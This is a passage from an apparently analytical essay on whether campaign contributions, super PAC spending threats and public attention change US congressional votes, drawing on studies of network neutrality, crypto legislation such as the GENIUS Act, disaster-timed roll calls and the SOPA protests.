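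Phone and cable companies opposed the amendment, while companies that relied on other firms' lines to reach customers, such as Google and Amazon, supported it. With help from specialists, Ferguson and colleagues identified companies that had taken a clear position and added up contributions from their executives, PACs and trade associations. They left out smaller companies whose position they could not establish.

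| | Voted for the amendment | Voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 141 | 58 |
| Republicans | 11 | 209 |
| Average received from companies that supported it | $3,900 | $2,450 |
| Average received from companies that opposed it | $21,590 | $28,160 |

Phone and cable companies and their allies gave members almost nine times as much as the other side did, and both sides gave more to members who voted their way. Party explains most of the differences in the table, though. Ninety-five per cent of Republicans voted against the amendment, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats, and phone companies had long leaned Republican.

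In *Fifty Shades of Green*, Ferguson and colleagues controlled for each member's party, how conservative the member's voting record was, the district's median income and similarities between neighbouring districts. They also tested the number of telecom jobs in the district, which did not seem to matter. Each additional $1,000 from opponents of the amendment raised the odds of a vote against it by 2.6 per cent (interval about 0.6 to 6 per cent). Each additional $1,000 from supporters cut those odds by about 14 per cent (interval about 5 to 25 per cent). The paper's text gives the cut as 24 per cent, but the odds ratio in its results, 0.863, works out at 14.

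For a member equally likely to vote either way, $1,000 from the phone and cable side would raise the chance of a vote against the amendment from 50 to 50.6 per cent. The same sum from the internet side, which included Google, would lower it to about 46 per cent. If both figures measured persuasion, a dollar from the internet side would have been more than five times as effective as a dollar from the phone and cable side.

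That is possible, because a small first gift may have more effect than the same amount added to $25,000. But friendly giving explains the result at least as well. Companies that had little to give and had only recently begun to organise on the issue would probably have given to members who had already shown interest in their cause. The model controls for party and general ideology, but neither fully predicts a member's view of internet regulation.

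The model also does not account for whether a member sat on the committee that wrote the bill. Committee members would attract more telecom money and would also have had their own reasons to defend their text. The model leaves out lobbying, pressure from party leaders, and messages from constituents, whom internet companies had worked hard to mobilize. The contributions run from 2004 to 2006, so some may have come after the vote. Because there was only one vote to study, the researchers could not compare members with their own earlier positions, as they had tried to do for Dodd-Frank, and they advise caution about the result.

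Even at face value, the estimates suggest that money did not decide the outcome. The average member had received about $25,800 from the amendment's opponents, and removing all of it would roughly halve the odds of a vote against. Applying that change to each party's average would shift about 9 Republicans and 23 Democrats, or 32 votes, while Markey was 59 votes short. The true number is probably lower than 32 because many members were certain to vote one way or the other. The calculation also leaves in the internet companies' money, which helps his side.

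Money could have mattered more before the bill reached the floor. Ferguson and colleagues point out that much of the fight over network neutrality took place in committees, which are too small for this kind of statistical analysis. A few votes there could have put the rules in the bill from the start, in which case Markey would not have needed a majority of the whole House to add them by amendment.

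### Testing later technology votes

Following the same members through several network neutrality votes would have been a better test, but Ferguson and colleagues judged it too much work, because they would have had to assemble contributions from every company on each side for every period. Kim (2025) has since used large language models to estimate interest groups' positions on bills in the seven Congresses from 2009 to early 2023, and released the results. These data remove part of the work, since a researcher could use them to identify which technology companies supported or opposed a bill, then match those companies with contributions and votes.

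More data will not by itself show whether contributions change votes. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Lalisse combined the text of bills with information about who funds each legislator and predicted individual votes with more than 90 per cent accuracy. The funding information improved the predictions beyond what party alone could do. But donor lists would help predict votes even if donors only gave to legislators who already agreed with them.

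A convincing test would need a change in technology companies' giving that members' votes did not cause. For example, a company might close its PAC after a merger or a scandal, and researchers could check whether the members who lost its money began to vote differently from similar members who had never received any. The test would work best on a narrow provision that came up repeatedly, such as an exemption or a reporting deadline, because earlier studies have found the largest effects there. It would cover only money given to candidates, not the much larger sums that super PACs spend, which could influence even members who receive no contributions.

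## Does the threat of election spending change how legislators act?

The threat of election spending probably changes how some legislators act, mainly on bills that few voters follow, but no published study appears to have measured how often. A super PAC can spend without limit, so a member may try not to offend it even if it never spends money on the member's race. Studies of the 2010 *Citizens United* ruling disagree about whether outside spending changed state policy. In the best-known recent case, the crypto industry's super PACs spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress passed the industry's first major bill the next year. Party control and the President's support explain most of the votes for it, though the threat may have won over some Democrats.

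### Contributions as the tip of an iceberg

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) offers another answer to Tullock's question of why donors spend so little. Researchers can see what a group gives, but not what it could have given to a candidate's opponent. In most earlier models, a group makes a separate deal with each candidate, but in this one, what it gives one candidate also depends on what the other does.

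Suppose a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she withholds her support. She will do as much for the group as she would for a $12,000 gift with no threat attached. The weaker candidate will offer about $8,000 worth of support to keep the group from raising its gift to his rival from $2,000 to $10,000. The group has spent $2,000 and obtained support that would otherwise have cost $20,000.

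A group doesn't have to spend money on a threat that works, so it can use the same money to threaten many members at once. In 1998, 11 sugar industry PACs each had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could threaten every House winner with $110,000 for an opponent. Those threats would total $48 million across 435 seats, about 40 times what the industry's PACs gave to House candidates. But all the sugar PACs together held only about $800,000, enough to carry out the threat against seven members.

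Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts. These PACs also gave more to candidates who won easily than to candidates in close races, while partisan PACs did the reverse. Giving to likely winners fits the threat theory, but a PAC that only wanted meetings with future members would do the same.

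The model implies that removing spending limits increases a group's influence, even if the largest groups then spend less because threatening to spend is enough.

### How a legislator might weigh the risk

A threat of election spending should change a legislator's vote when the expected electoral loss from defying it exceeds the gain, as in this example with invented numbers. A House member thinks that voting for the imagined AI bill would raise her chance of re-election by 0.2 percentage points, because voters like the bill but few will notice her vote. A super PAC opposes the bill. She sees a 5 per cent chance that it will spend $3 million against her if she votes yes, which she expects would cut her chance of re-election by 10 points. The expected loss is 0.5 points, more than the 0.2 she would gain, so she votes no. The super PAC has spent nothing on her race, so a researcher comparing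 its spending with her vote would find no connection.

She would vote no whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 2 per cent. The table shows how that threshold changes if voters care more about the bill or if her seat is safer.

| | Attack would cost her 10 points (close race) | Attack would cost her 1 point (safe seat) |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure bill, yes vote worth 0.2 points | 2% | 20% |
| Prominent bill, yes vote worth 2 points | 20% | No threat is enough |

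The risk also depends on how many other members defy the group. Suppose a super PAC has $15 million, enough to attack five members. If 100 members defy it, each faces a 5 per cent risk of being attacked. If only five do, it can attack them all. Members are therefore safer voting against a group's wishes together, and party leaders can help by organising them.

A super PAC's threat to punish legislators for a vote has a credibility problem, because an attack after the vote cannot change the result. The attack is worth the money only if it frightens other members before later votes. The group therefore has good reason to pick a few targets and make sure everyone in Congress hears about the attacks.

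### Does outside spending win elections?

An attack could plausibly lower a member's chance of re-election by 10 points only in a close race. If an attack takes one point off a member's share of the vote, and forecasts of that share typically miss by four points, a member expecting 52 per cent of the vote would see her chance of winning fall from about 69 to 60 per cent. For a member expecting 60 per cent of the vote, the chance of winning would fall by less than one point.

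Even a one-point loss is larger than the effect of most campaign contact in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 experiments and similar studies and ran nine more. Contact in the last two months before the election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800 (interval −0.29 to 0.55). Earlier contact sometimes had an immediate effect, but the effect faded before election day. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so the evidence on television is thinner.

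Television advertising moves more votes when voters know little about the candidates. Its effect is larger in House and Senate races than in presidential ones, and larger still in races for offices such as state treasurer. Even there, a very large advantage in advertising usually shifts the result by only one or two percentage points.

Campaigning should persuade more voters in primaries, where they cannot rely on party labels, but the evidence for this is weaker than campaigners often assume. Kalla and Broockman's average effect for primaries was 4.5 points, with an interval of −1.4 to 10.4, and the two most precise estimates were only 0.4 and 1.4. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, found effects similar to or somewhat smaller than those in general elections. They also found that trailing candidates often gained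 support when rivals attacked them, apparently because the attacks made them look like serious contenders. Effects could be larger in House primaries, which get far less coverage than presidential primaries and where a super PAC may be voters' main source of information.

Members may fear an attack more than these figures justify. They know that an attack can lose them votes and also take up their time, because they have to raise money to respond. To match $3 million, a candidate would need about 857 donors who each gave the $3,500 limit.

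### What happened after Citizens United?

*Citizens United* overturned bans on corporate spending in 23 states, most of which had also banned union spending. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) compared each of these states with a weighted mix of unaffected states that had followed the same trend before 2010. Independent spending rose by 127 per cent in the affected states and 48 per cent elsewhere.

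Policy in the affected states then moved in directions businesses favour. Top corporate tax rates were about 4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, or about 8 per cent lower in the eight states that had banned only corporate spending. For a 7 per cent tax rate, a 4 per cent reduction is about 0.28 percentage points. Laws on lawsuits also became more favourable to corporate defendants. The researchers found no clear change in laws on abortion, guns or the compulsory purchase of land, which matter less to most companies.

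Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling and found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or tax breaks for individual firms. They compared the two groups of states before and after 2010. They consider this method more reliable than building a weighted comparison for each state, which depends more on the researcher's judgement.

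The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 per cent, so they would probably have missed a 4 per cent cut. They did not study lawsuits, where Gilens and colleagues also found a shift. Together, the studies suggest that the ruling had little or no effect on state taxes.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies need not spend much if officeholders know they could, but even the positive result does not show that legislators were afraid. Policy may instead have changed because different people won. Earlier studies found that the ruling helped Republicans win more state legislative seats, and Balles (2024) found that the Republican share of television advertisements in governors' races rose by 11 points. However, abortion and gun policy did not clearly shift, which counts somewhat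 against this explanation, since a more Republican legislature would probably have changed those laws too.

### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake is a super PAC that gets most of its money from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It works with two other super PACs, Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats. The network entered 2024 with about $85 million, more than the super PACs on both sides of the gun debate had raised combined, according to Fortune (2024).

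Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a House Democrat running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million on advertisements against her, and she finished third in the March primary, about 16 points short of a place in the general election. Few estimates of advertising's effect come close to 16 points, so she would probably have lost anyway. Her defeat could still worry other members, because Fairshake's advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, and having voters who agreed with them on the issue would not protect them.

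The network also rewarded allies. By June 2024 Fairshake had spent more than $122,000 each on Dusty Johnson, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, who had both helped write a House crypto bill. That autumn the network spent about $10 million each to help elect the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego to the Senate. It spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11.

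*How Fairshake has shaken out so far* (Axios, June 2024) reported that CNBC credited the super PAC Fairshake with success in 33 of its first 35 races. After the election, press reports said its network had won 53 of 58 races. A super PAC could achieve that record without changing any result. If it backed 50 candidates in safe seats, each with a 98 per cent chance of winning, and eight candidates with an even chance, it should expect 49 wins from the first group and four from the second, or 53 in total.

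Other groups' money makes the record still harder to interpret. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* counted 65 races in which the network spent money. In 61 of them, the pro-Israel lobbying group American Israel Public Affairs Committee, its employees, or its super PAC had also spent money.

Money spent on safe seats may still be useful, as Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts, because it earns the goodwill of people who are sure to be in Congress. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) quotes a reporter who suggests the same motive for AI super PACs. But earning a sure winner's goodwill doesn't show that a group can defeat its opponents, and the threat depends on that ability.

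### Did the spending produce the GENIUS Act?

The GENIUS Act of 2025 created federal rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The Senate passed it by 68 to 30 in June and the House by 308 to 122 in July, and President Trump signed it the next day. The industry had wanted a law of this kind, and it became law less than nine months after the 2024 election.

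Republicans had reasons to support the bill that had little to do with fear of Fairshake. Their party controlled both chambers, and Trump, who had campaigned on helping the industry, urged Congress to act. Fifty Republican senators and 206 Republican representatives voted for the bill. Republicans would have controlled the Senate with 52 seats even if they had lost the Ohio race.

The spending could have mattered more among Democrats, since the bill needed at least seven of their votes to reach 60 in the Senate and received 18. But many Democrats had supported crypto bills before most of the 2024 spending. In May 2024 the Senate voted 60 to 38 to overturn regulators' guidance on holding crypto for customers (Fortune, 2024). Republicans then had 49 seats, so at least 11 members of the Democratic caucus voted yes.

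The House has passed two similar crypto bills, which allows a closer comparison. The first, FIT21, passed in May 2024 and would divide oversight of crypto between two federal agencies. The second, the CLARITY Act, passed in July 2025, on the same day as the GENIUS Act.

| House vote | Democrats for | Democrats against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, May 2024 | 71 | 133 | 35% |
| CLARITY Act, July 2025 | 78 | 134 | 37% |
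| GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 102 | 110 | 48% |

Democratic support rose by only two points between the two similar bills, although the industry spent most of its 2024 money between those votes. Support differed much more between the two bills passed on the same day, and the threat cannot explain that gap because members faced the same super PACs on both. However, some threat already existed at the first vote in May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat. Democrats also had a new reason to vote no in 2025 because Trump's family had gone into the crypto business, so greater fear of Fairshake could have offset greater opposition.

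Lobbying and constituent contact are further explanations. Members of Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit launched by Coinbase, had emailed or called Congress more than 200,000 times by mid-2024. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, told constituents that she had voted for FIT21 after 103 of them contacted her, according to Fortune (2024). Eshoo was about to retire, so she was not facing re-election.

The Senate votes provide weak support for the deterrence argument. None of the four Democrats who had announced that they would retire in 2026 voted for the GENIUS Act, as one would expect if fear of attack moved their colleagues. But if retirement made no difference, chance alone would produce that result about one time in eight. Thirteen of the 18 Democrats who voted yes did not face voters again until 2028 or later. Gallego, whom the network had helped elect, was among the Democrats who blocked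 the bill in May 2025, and he voted for it after its sponsors agreed to changes.

Most likely, Republican control and Trump's support put the bill on the agenda, and lobbying and existing sympathy account for many of the Democratic votes. The threat of election spending may have added a few more votes or discouraged some Democrats from fighting harder, which roll calls would not show.

### The 2026 elections

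By May 2026, well into the next election cycle, Fairshake had $165 million and had not announced which races it would enter, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Republicans had just moved the CLARITY Act out of the Senate Banking Committee and were angry that Fairshake was not helping them. The delay had an advantage for the crypto industry, because members of both parties could still hope for the money or fear that it would be spent against them.

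Crypto PACs then spent more than $170 million on the 2026 midterms, with poor results. They spent $40 million of it supporting Brown's opponent for Ohio's other Senate seat, but Brown won (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). The industry had also spent about $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost. The main difference was probably the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026.

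White (2026) counted crypto and AI super PACs together in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. By the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a declared winner. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They had not lost any safe races. The losses do not prove that the advertisements had no effect, since the super PACs may have spent the most where their candidates were in trouble.

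The results give members a reason to fear the crypto industry less, but its super PACs still have nearly $90 million left of about $260 million. That is enough to pay for two more campaigns the size of the one in Ohio, or to spend $3 million against each of almost 30 House members. Many of those members could face a primary that gets far less press coverage than a Senate race.

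## When does public attention outweigh organised interests?

Public attention limits how far legislators favour organised interests, but it seems to change only a small share of votes. Just before a natural disaster, House members vote with their main donors about 80 per cent of the time. In the three days after one, when the news covers less politics, they do so about 86 per cent of the time. Legislators' own ideology matters more than attention does. Attention doesn't always help supporters of regulation, because technology companies can ask their users for support.

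### Opinions that voters might form later

Few voters have an opinion on most bills, but the political scientist Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators also worry about opinions voters could form later, which he called potential preferences. According to adambrown.info's *Arnold*, a set of notes on the book, a member considers every group that might care about a policy, including people who are paying no attention now. The member estimates what each group would want and how strongly, and how likely inattentive people are to form a view. If these estimates don't favour one option, the member decides on other grounds.

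This worry could change the vote of the House member in the earlier example. She opposed the imagined AI bill because voting yes would raise her chance of re-election by 0.2 points, but the risk of a super PAC attack would lower it by 0.5. Suppose she also sees a 4 per cent chance that a serious AI accident will make her vote an issue before the election, and that having voted no would then lower her chance by 10 points. Avoiding that risk adds 0.4 points to the benefit of voting yes, bringing it to 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 she would lose. This is true even if nobody in her district has heard of the bill when she votes.

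Her risk depends on whether an opponent could trace the harm to her vote. Party leaders can make that harder, for example by putting a provision inside a must-pass bill or holding a voice vote. If that cut the 4 per cent chance to 1 per cent, the case for voting yes would fall to 0.3 points and she would side with the super PAC, whose lobbyists would probably still know what she had done.

*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* tested part of this theory with two survey experiments. Political elites cared whether people could trace a policy, or the problem it addressed, back to them. Prospective voters were indifferent to whether either could be traced. Legislators may therefore fear more blame than voters would give them, though a survey can't show how voters would react to a real accident and an advertisement about it.

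### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's main finding in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is that business has less power over issues that get more public attention. In the words of the last chapter, "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject that matters greatly to managers but that few voters follow. Managers got to make the rules, which he attributes to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them rather than to campaign donations.

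Legislators defer to companies on technical subjects because companies have the expertise. They often hand such questions to expert committees, where many of the experts are managers or company appointees, as Culpepper (2021) explains in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. When the public isn't paying attention, usually only other businesses object. Strong labour unions in Denmark also benefit from making deals out of the public eye.

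Much of an AI safety bill is technical, and few voters will follow how it defines a covered model or how many days a company has to report an incident. If Culpepper is right, companies should have the most influence over these details, even when the bill is well known.

### When users defend the company

Technology companies may keep their influence even on issues the public follows. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that companies such as Google, Amazon and Uber have "platform power" because so many people use their services every day. Politicians hesitate to take away services their voters rely on, so the companies benefit without having to lobby. In a Pew survey from early 2018, 56 per cent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while only 39 per cent wanted the government to do it.

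Companies can also mobilise their users directly. Google used its own services to urge Australians to oppose laws that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. Earlier, in 2012, American internet companies and their users joined forces against SOPA, an anti-piracy bill.

Culpepper and Thelen expect users' loyalty to stop protecting a platform company when an issue sets users against it or leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that intelligence agencies were collecting data through companies such as Google and Facebook. The European Parliament was then working on a privacy law that had drawn heavy lobbying and little public interest. Outrage at the revelations helped make the law much stronger. In Denmark, opponents of Uber campaigned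 on tax evasion and the welfare state, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

In 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. In a poll soon afterwards, 56 per cent of Americans named Facebook the technology company they trusted least, compared with 5 per cent for Google. California then passed a broad privacy law within a week of its drafting. The scandal was probably not the only reason for the speed. Legislators also wanted to keep a privacy measure off the ballot, and its backers had agreed to withdraw it if the law passed in time.

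Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and they acknowledge that platform power is too recent for a systematic test. They also accept that users have little reason to oppose rules that leave a service just as convenient. A law that makes AI developers publish safety plans would not obviously make a chatbot less useful, so users might not defend the company. They would have more reason to do so if the law delayed new models or raised prices.

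### When disasters push politics off the news

Researchers can isolate the effect of attention by studying votes held just after a disaster, which takes up news coverage for reasons unrelated to the bill.

In *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, Balles, Matter and Stutzer studied 666 House roll calls on final passage from 2005 to 2018. They first estimated what each district wanted on each bill from its political donors. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, assigns individual donors to interest groups, mostly by employer. MapLight, a nonpartisan organisation, records which groups support or oppose a bill. A donor who works for a wind-power company therefore counts as a supporter of any bill that the alternative energy industry backs. If more than 62.5 per cent of a district's donors with a known position were on one side, they treated that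 side as the district's view. They left out closer cases.

These estimates correlate strongly with surveys and with the results of California ballot measures, but they describe donors, who are a small and fairly wealthy group. A district where many AI company employees donate could therefore count as opposed to an AI safety bill that most of its residents support.

To measure pressure from donors, the researchers added up the money each member had received in the previous election cycle from the PACs of groups that disagreed with the member's district. They identified the deadliest natural disasters, accidents, terrorist attacks and mass shootings in the United States and confirmed that national politics got less coverage around those dates. For example, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, on 17 June 2015, and the next day the House voted to repeal a tax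 on medical devices. Of the 666 votes, 63 took place on the days when the public was most distracted.

Members who had received an extra $11,000 from groups at odds with their district were 8.3 percentage points less likely to vote the district's way on ordinary days, and 20.8 points less likely on the most distracted days. Distraction did not clearly change the link between money and votes when the groups agreed with the district, or when the district's donors were closely divided. Both results fit the theory, since a member in either position has less to hide. The researchers also randomly labelled ordinary days as distracted 1,000 times and never found an effect as large as the real one.

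However, the size of the effect depends heavily on a few very large sums. When Balles and colleagues capped the money from groups at odds with the district at $14,000 per member, a typical difference of $3,600 was associated with a drop of 13.6 points on ordinary days and about 18 on the most distracted ones. With this cap, distraction strengthened the link between money and votes by about a third instead of more than doubling it. There was no extra effect on the 95 votes held on moderately distracted days.

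Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2025) studied a similar question in *Pandering in the Shadows*, using only natural disasters. In an earlier version, *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (2018), they point out that an interest group might change its own position after a mass shooting. They also took groups' positions from MapLight, and they counted members as voting with their donors if they took the side that had given them more money. For instance, Patrick McHenry, a North Carolina Republican, voted for a bill to weaken consumer protection in car loans after receiving $254,050 from its supporters and $1,000 from its opponents.

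The American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025) covers more than 1,500 bills and finds that legislators agreed with their donors about 80 per cent of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86 per cent in the three days from its start. Agreement then returned to normal. In the 2018 version, the change also appeared among legislators whose states the disaster had not touched. Legislators became more likely to vote yes if their donors supported a bill and no if their donors opposed it, which disaster relief added to the bills could not easily explain.

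Unlike Balles and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues did not estimate what voters wanted, so some members who voted with their donors may also have been voting with their districts. They also do not claim that the money bought the votes. Members may feel freer to follow their own views, which their donors share, when fewer people are watching.

The 2018 version of the study found that the main networks cut political coverage by only about 36 seconds in a half-hour newscast on the day of a disaster. A six-point change is surprising alongside so small a cut, particularly since an opponent can use a recorded vote years later. Other kinds of attention probably fell too. *Moral Hazard and Special Interests in Congress* (2019), another version of the study, found that local newspapers mentioned individual members less often and people made fewer online searches about Congress.

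The two teams disagree about whether House leaders take advantage of disasters. Balles and colleagues found signs of it under divided government, when votes held on the days the public was most distracted involved about nine more majority-party members whose donors supported the bill and whose districts opposed it. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that leaders held more votes after disasters or chose bills that mattered more to donors. This disagreement barely affects the main result, because Balles and colleagues identified only seven votes that leaders had probably timed this way, and the effect was about as large on the other votes.

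The two studies used nearly the same data, so their agreement on the main result is weaker confirmation than if they had used separate data.

### What a six-point shift could change

A six-point shift towards donors could decide a close vote or have no effect on it, depending on how donors are divided. The table assumes that all 435 House members vote and that each becomes six percentage points more likely to take their main donors' side.

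| Members whose main donors support the bill | Members whose main donors oppose it | Extra yes votes | Largest defeat this would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | 0 | 26 | 192 to 243 |
| 326 | 109 | 13 | 205 to 230 |
| 218 | 217 | 0 | None |

Votes this close are fairly common. Between 1997 and 2002, Republicans won 26.4 per cent of the votes that divided the parties by 20 votes or fewer, according to Good Authority's *How Fox made Republicans more Republican and Democrats more Republican too*. Thirteen members changing sides would reverse any of those results. But party leaders press hardest on close votes, so fewer members may be free to switch sides than the average suggests.

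Large disasters are too rare to affect much legislation directly. Kaplan and colleagues counted 200 in about thirteen years, so the three-day windows cover at most one day in eight. The studies are more useful as evidence of how members behave when they expect no coverage, as is normal for most bills. A disaster should not affect a bill the press would have ignored anyway. If so, the six-point average comes from the minority of bills that would have made the news, and the effect on those must be larger.

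### Electing people who already agree

The disaster studies are about pressure on legislators already in office. Matsusaka compared state roll calls with referendum results on the same laws and found that voters get their way mainly by electing people who share their ideology. Legislators voted with their district 92.9 per cent of the time when their ideology matched the district's opinion on a law, and 27.9 per cent of the time when the two conflicted.

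District opinion still made a difference. If support for a law in the district rose from 40 to 60 per cent, an ideologically opposed legislator's chance of voting for it rose from about 20 to 50 per cent. But in an evenly divided district, an opposed legislator had a 35 per cent chance of voting yes, compared with 86 per cent for a sympathetic one.

Some legislators have acted against public opinion that they almost certainly knew about. In 2000, Alaska's legislature passed a law on hunting wolves from the air, overriding a ban that voters had approved less than four years earlier. Voters then rejected the new law in 29 of the 40 House districts.

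The results on press attention were mixed. Legislators voted with their districts 16.9 percentage points more often on laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it did not cover. When Matsusaka compared each legislator's votes on different laws, the gap shrank to 4.6 points, which could be due to chance.

That result doesn't contradict the disaster studies. The margin of error on the 4.6 points is about 7 points either way, so his data can't rule out an effect of six points. Every law in his sample had also drawn enough opposition for someone to gather signatures for a referendum, so few can have been truly obscure. House members were already voting with their donors 80 per cent of the time before a disaster, and ideology could explain much of that agreement.

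If Matsusaka is right, publicity will seldom win over a legislator who is ideologically opposed to a bill, and large policy changes will depend more on who gets elected. This may apply less to new technology issues, because he excluded laws with no clear partisan leaning from his comparison, and ideology is a weaker guide to votes where the parties have not yet taken sides.

### After a scandal or an accident

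Public attention can get a bill a vote without increasing support for it. The economist Matthew Kahn studied five shocks, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. According to The New Republic's *Disaster Votes*, Congress voted on new rules soon after each one, but its members were no more likely than before to vote for regulation. Since most bills never get a vote, getting one may still be the most valuable effect of attention, and the disaster studies would not measure that effect.

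Public attention also fades, and laws take time to write and enforce. The Blavatnik School notes that public anger after technology scandals can be short-lived, and expects courts and competition authorities to keep challenging the companies for longer than politicians who depend on public opinion. A company can also wait until an agency writes the detailed rules, when the press may have moved on and the company's experts are in demand again.

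Publicity can favour either side. Culpepper describes Swiss referendums in which business lost on immigration and executive pay, two issues that voters followed closely. But business groups were united against a proposed inheritance tax and defeated it, partly by persuading the press that it would destroy small and medium-sized companies. When companies disagree with each other, they find it harder to control how the press presents a question.

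Partisan coverage can push legislators towards one party's positions. Fox News spread across the country gradually in the late 1990s and early 2000s, so researchers could compare members whose districts had the channel with those whose districts did not. Near elections, its presence moved members of both parties towards Republican positions, according to Good Authority. *A New Sheriff in Town*, a book on the channel's influence on politicians, found that the effects were real but smaller and less uniform than one might expect. Culpepper also warns that attention is a weaker check on business when people get their news from different outlets, which often cover different stories. A Democrat and a Republican voting on the same AI bill could therefore hear from constituents who barely agree on what it does.

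All of these studies measure coverage or, at most, online searches, not how much voters care. Someone may read about an AI bill, support it and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The disaster studies also show only what happens when attention to politics in general falls for a few days. Making one obscure bill famous could have a larger effect, because the voters who noticed would know which vote to look for.

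## What decided the best-known votes on internet and platform bills?

Party leaders, who choose which bills reach the floor, affected these outcomes more than members who changed their minds. Of seven well-known internet bills since 2012, four became law, none lost a floor vote and two never got one. Protest by internet users stopped the copyright bill SOPA, but a similar campaign by TikTok in 2024 failed and may have backfired. Child safety bills usually passed by huge margins, yet the most ambitious of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, had not become law by late August 2026.

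### The SOPA blackout

Film and music companies wanted to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated work. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let the Justice Department get court orders against such sites. The orders would have required search engines and payment companies to stop dealing with the sites and, in the early drafts, internet providers to block them. Internet companies objected to policing the web for Hollywood.

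PIPA looked likely to pass. It had 39 co-sponsors, 16 of them Republicans, according to The New American, a conservative magazine, and Senate majority leader Harry Reid planned a vote for 24 January 2012. On 18 January, Wikipedia blacked out its English-language site for 24 hours. About 7,000 sites took part in the protest, Rashid (2012) reported in *SOPA, PIPA Protest Boosted Awareness, Forced Congress to Shift Support*. Google's petition collected at least 4.5 million signatures, according to the Pew Research Center. That is twice the 2.2 million messages that *Writing Your Representatives* estimates it takes to change one outcome in Congress, but congressional staff give petitions less weight than letters.

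The news organisation ProPublica kept a running count of members' positions on the two bills:

| Position | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | not counted | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

The Longest Now's blog post *SOPA* (2012) reported that opposition rose from 28 to 61 per cent, but those percentages cover only members who had taken a side. As a share of everyone in Congress, opponents rose from 6 to 19 per cent, or to 26 per cent including those leaning no. Most of the new critics had not declared a position before. The number of critics grew by 111 while the number of supporters fell by 15, so former supporters made up at most about one in seven of the new critics.

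At least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, by ProPublica's count, and EFF, a digital rights group, cited a report that seven of the Senate's 19 new opponents had been co-sponsors. ProPublica's categories were rough. It still listed Senator Ben Cardin as a supporter because he remained a co-sponsor, although he had said he would not vote for the bill as written.

In the Senate, declared supporters of the bill still outnumbered opponents by 37 to 22 on the evening of 19 January, according to ProPublica figures that Thoeny (2012) copied into a blog comment. Another count found 18 senators opposed and 12 leaning against, together 11 short of the 41 needed to block the bill. Reid first told Democrats that they could vote as they wished, then called off the vote on 20 January. About 35 senators were uncommitted, and a vote would have forced them to choose between film companies and millions of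 angry internet users.

The blackout was only one of the causes. The White House had criticised parts of the bills on 14 January, and House leaders had already signalled that SOPA would not get a vote without broader agreement. SOPA's sponsors were also giving up the provision on blocking by internet providers. The protest therefore mattered more to PIPA, which was scheduled for a vote, than to SOPA, which was already in trouble. Internet users also had a rich ally in Google, so the case is little evidence of what the public can do when no industry is on its side.

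### Internet providers and browsing histories

Internet users had no such ally in 2017, when the House voted to repeal the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) broadband privacy rules. The rules required broadband providers to get customers' permission before selling their browsing activity to advertisers (Chen, 2017). Internet providers, advertisers and technology companies all opposed them, according to Next TV's *House Votes to Repeal FCC Privacy Rules*. The rules did not apply to companies such as Google, but those companies had reason to fear similar rules for websites. AT&T and Comcast each reported spending at least $14 million on lobbying in 2016, across all issues, and consumer groups had nothing comparable.

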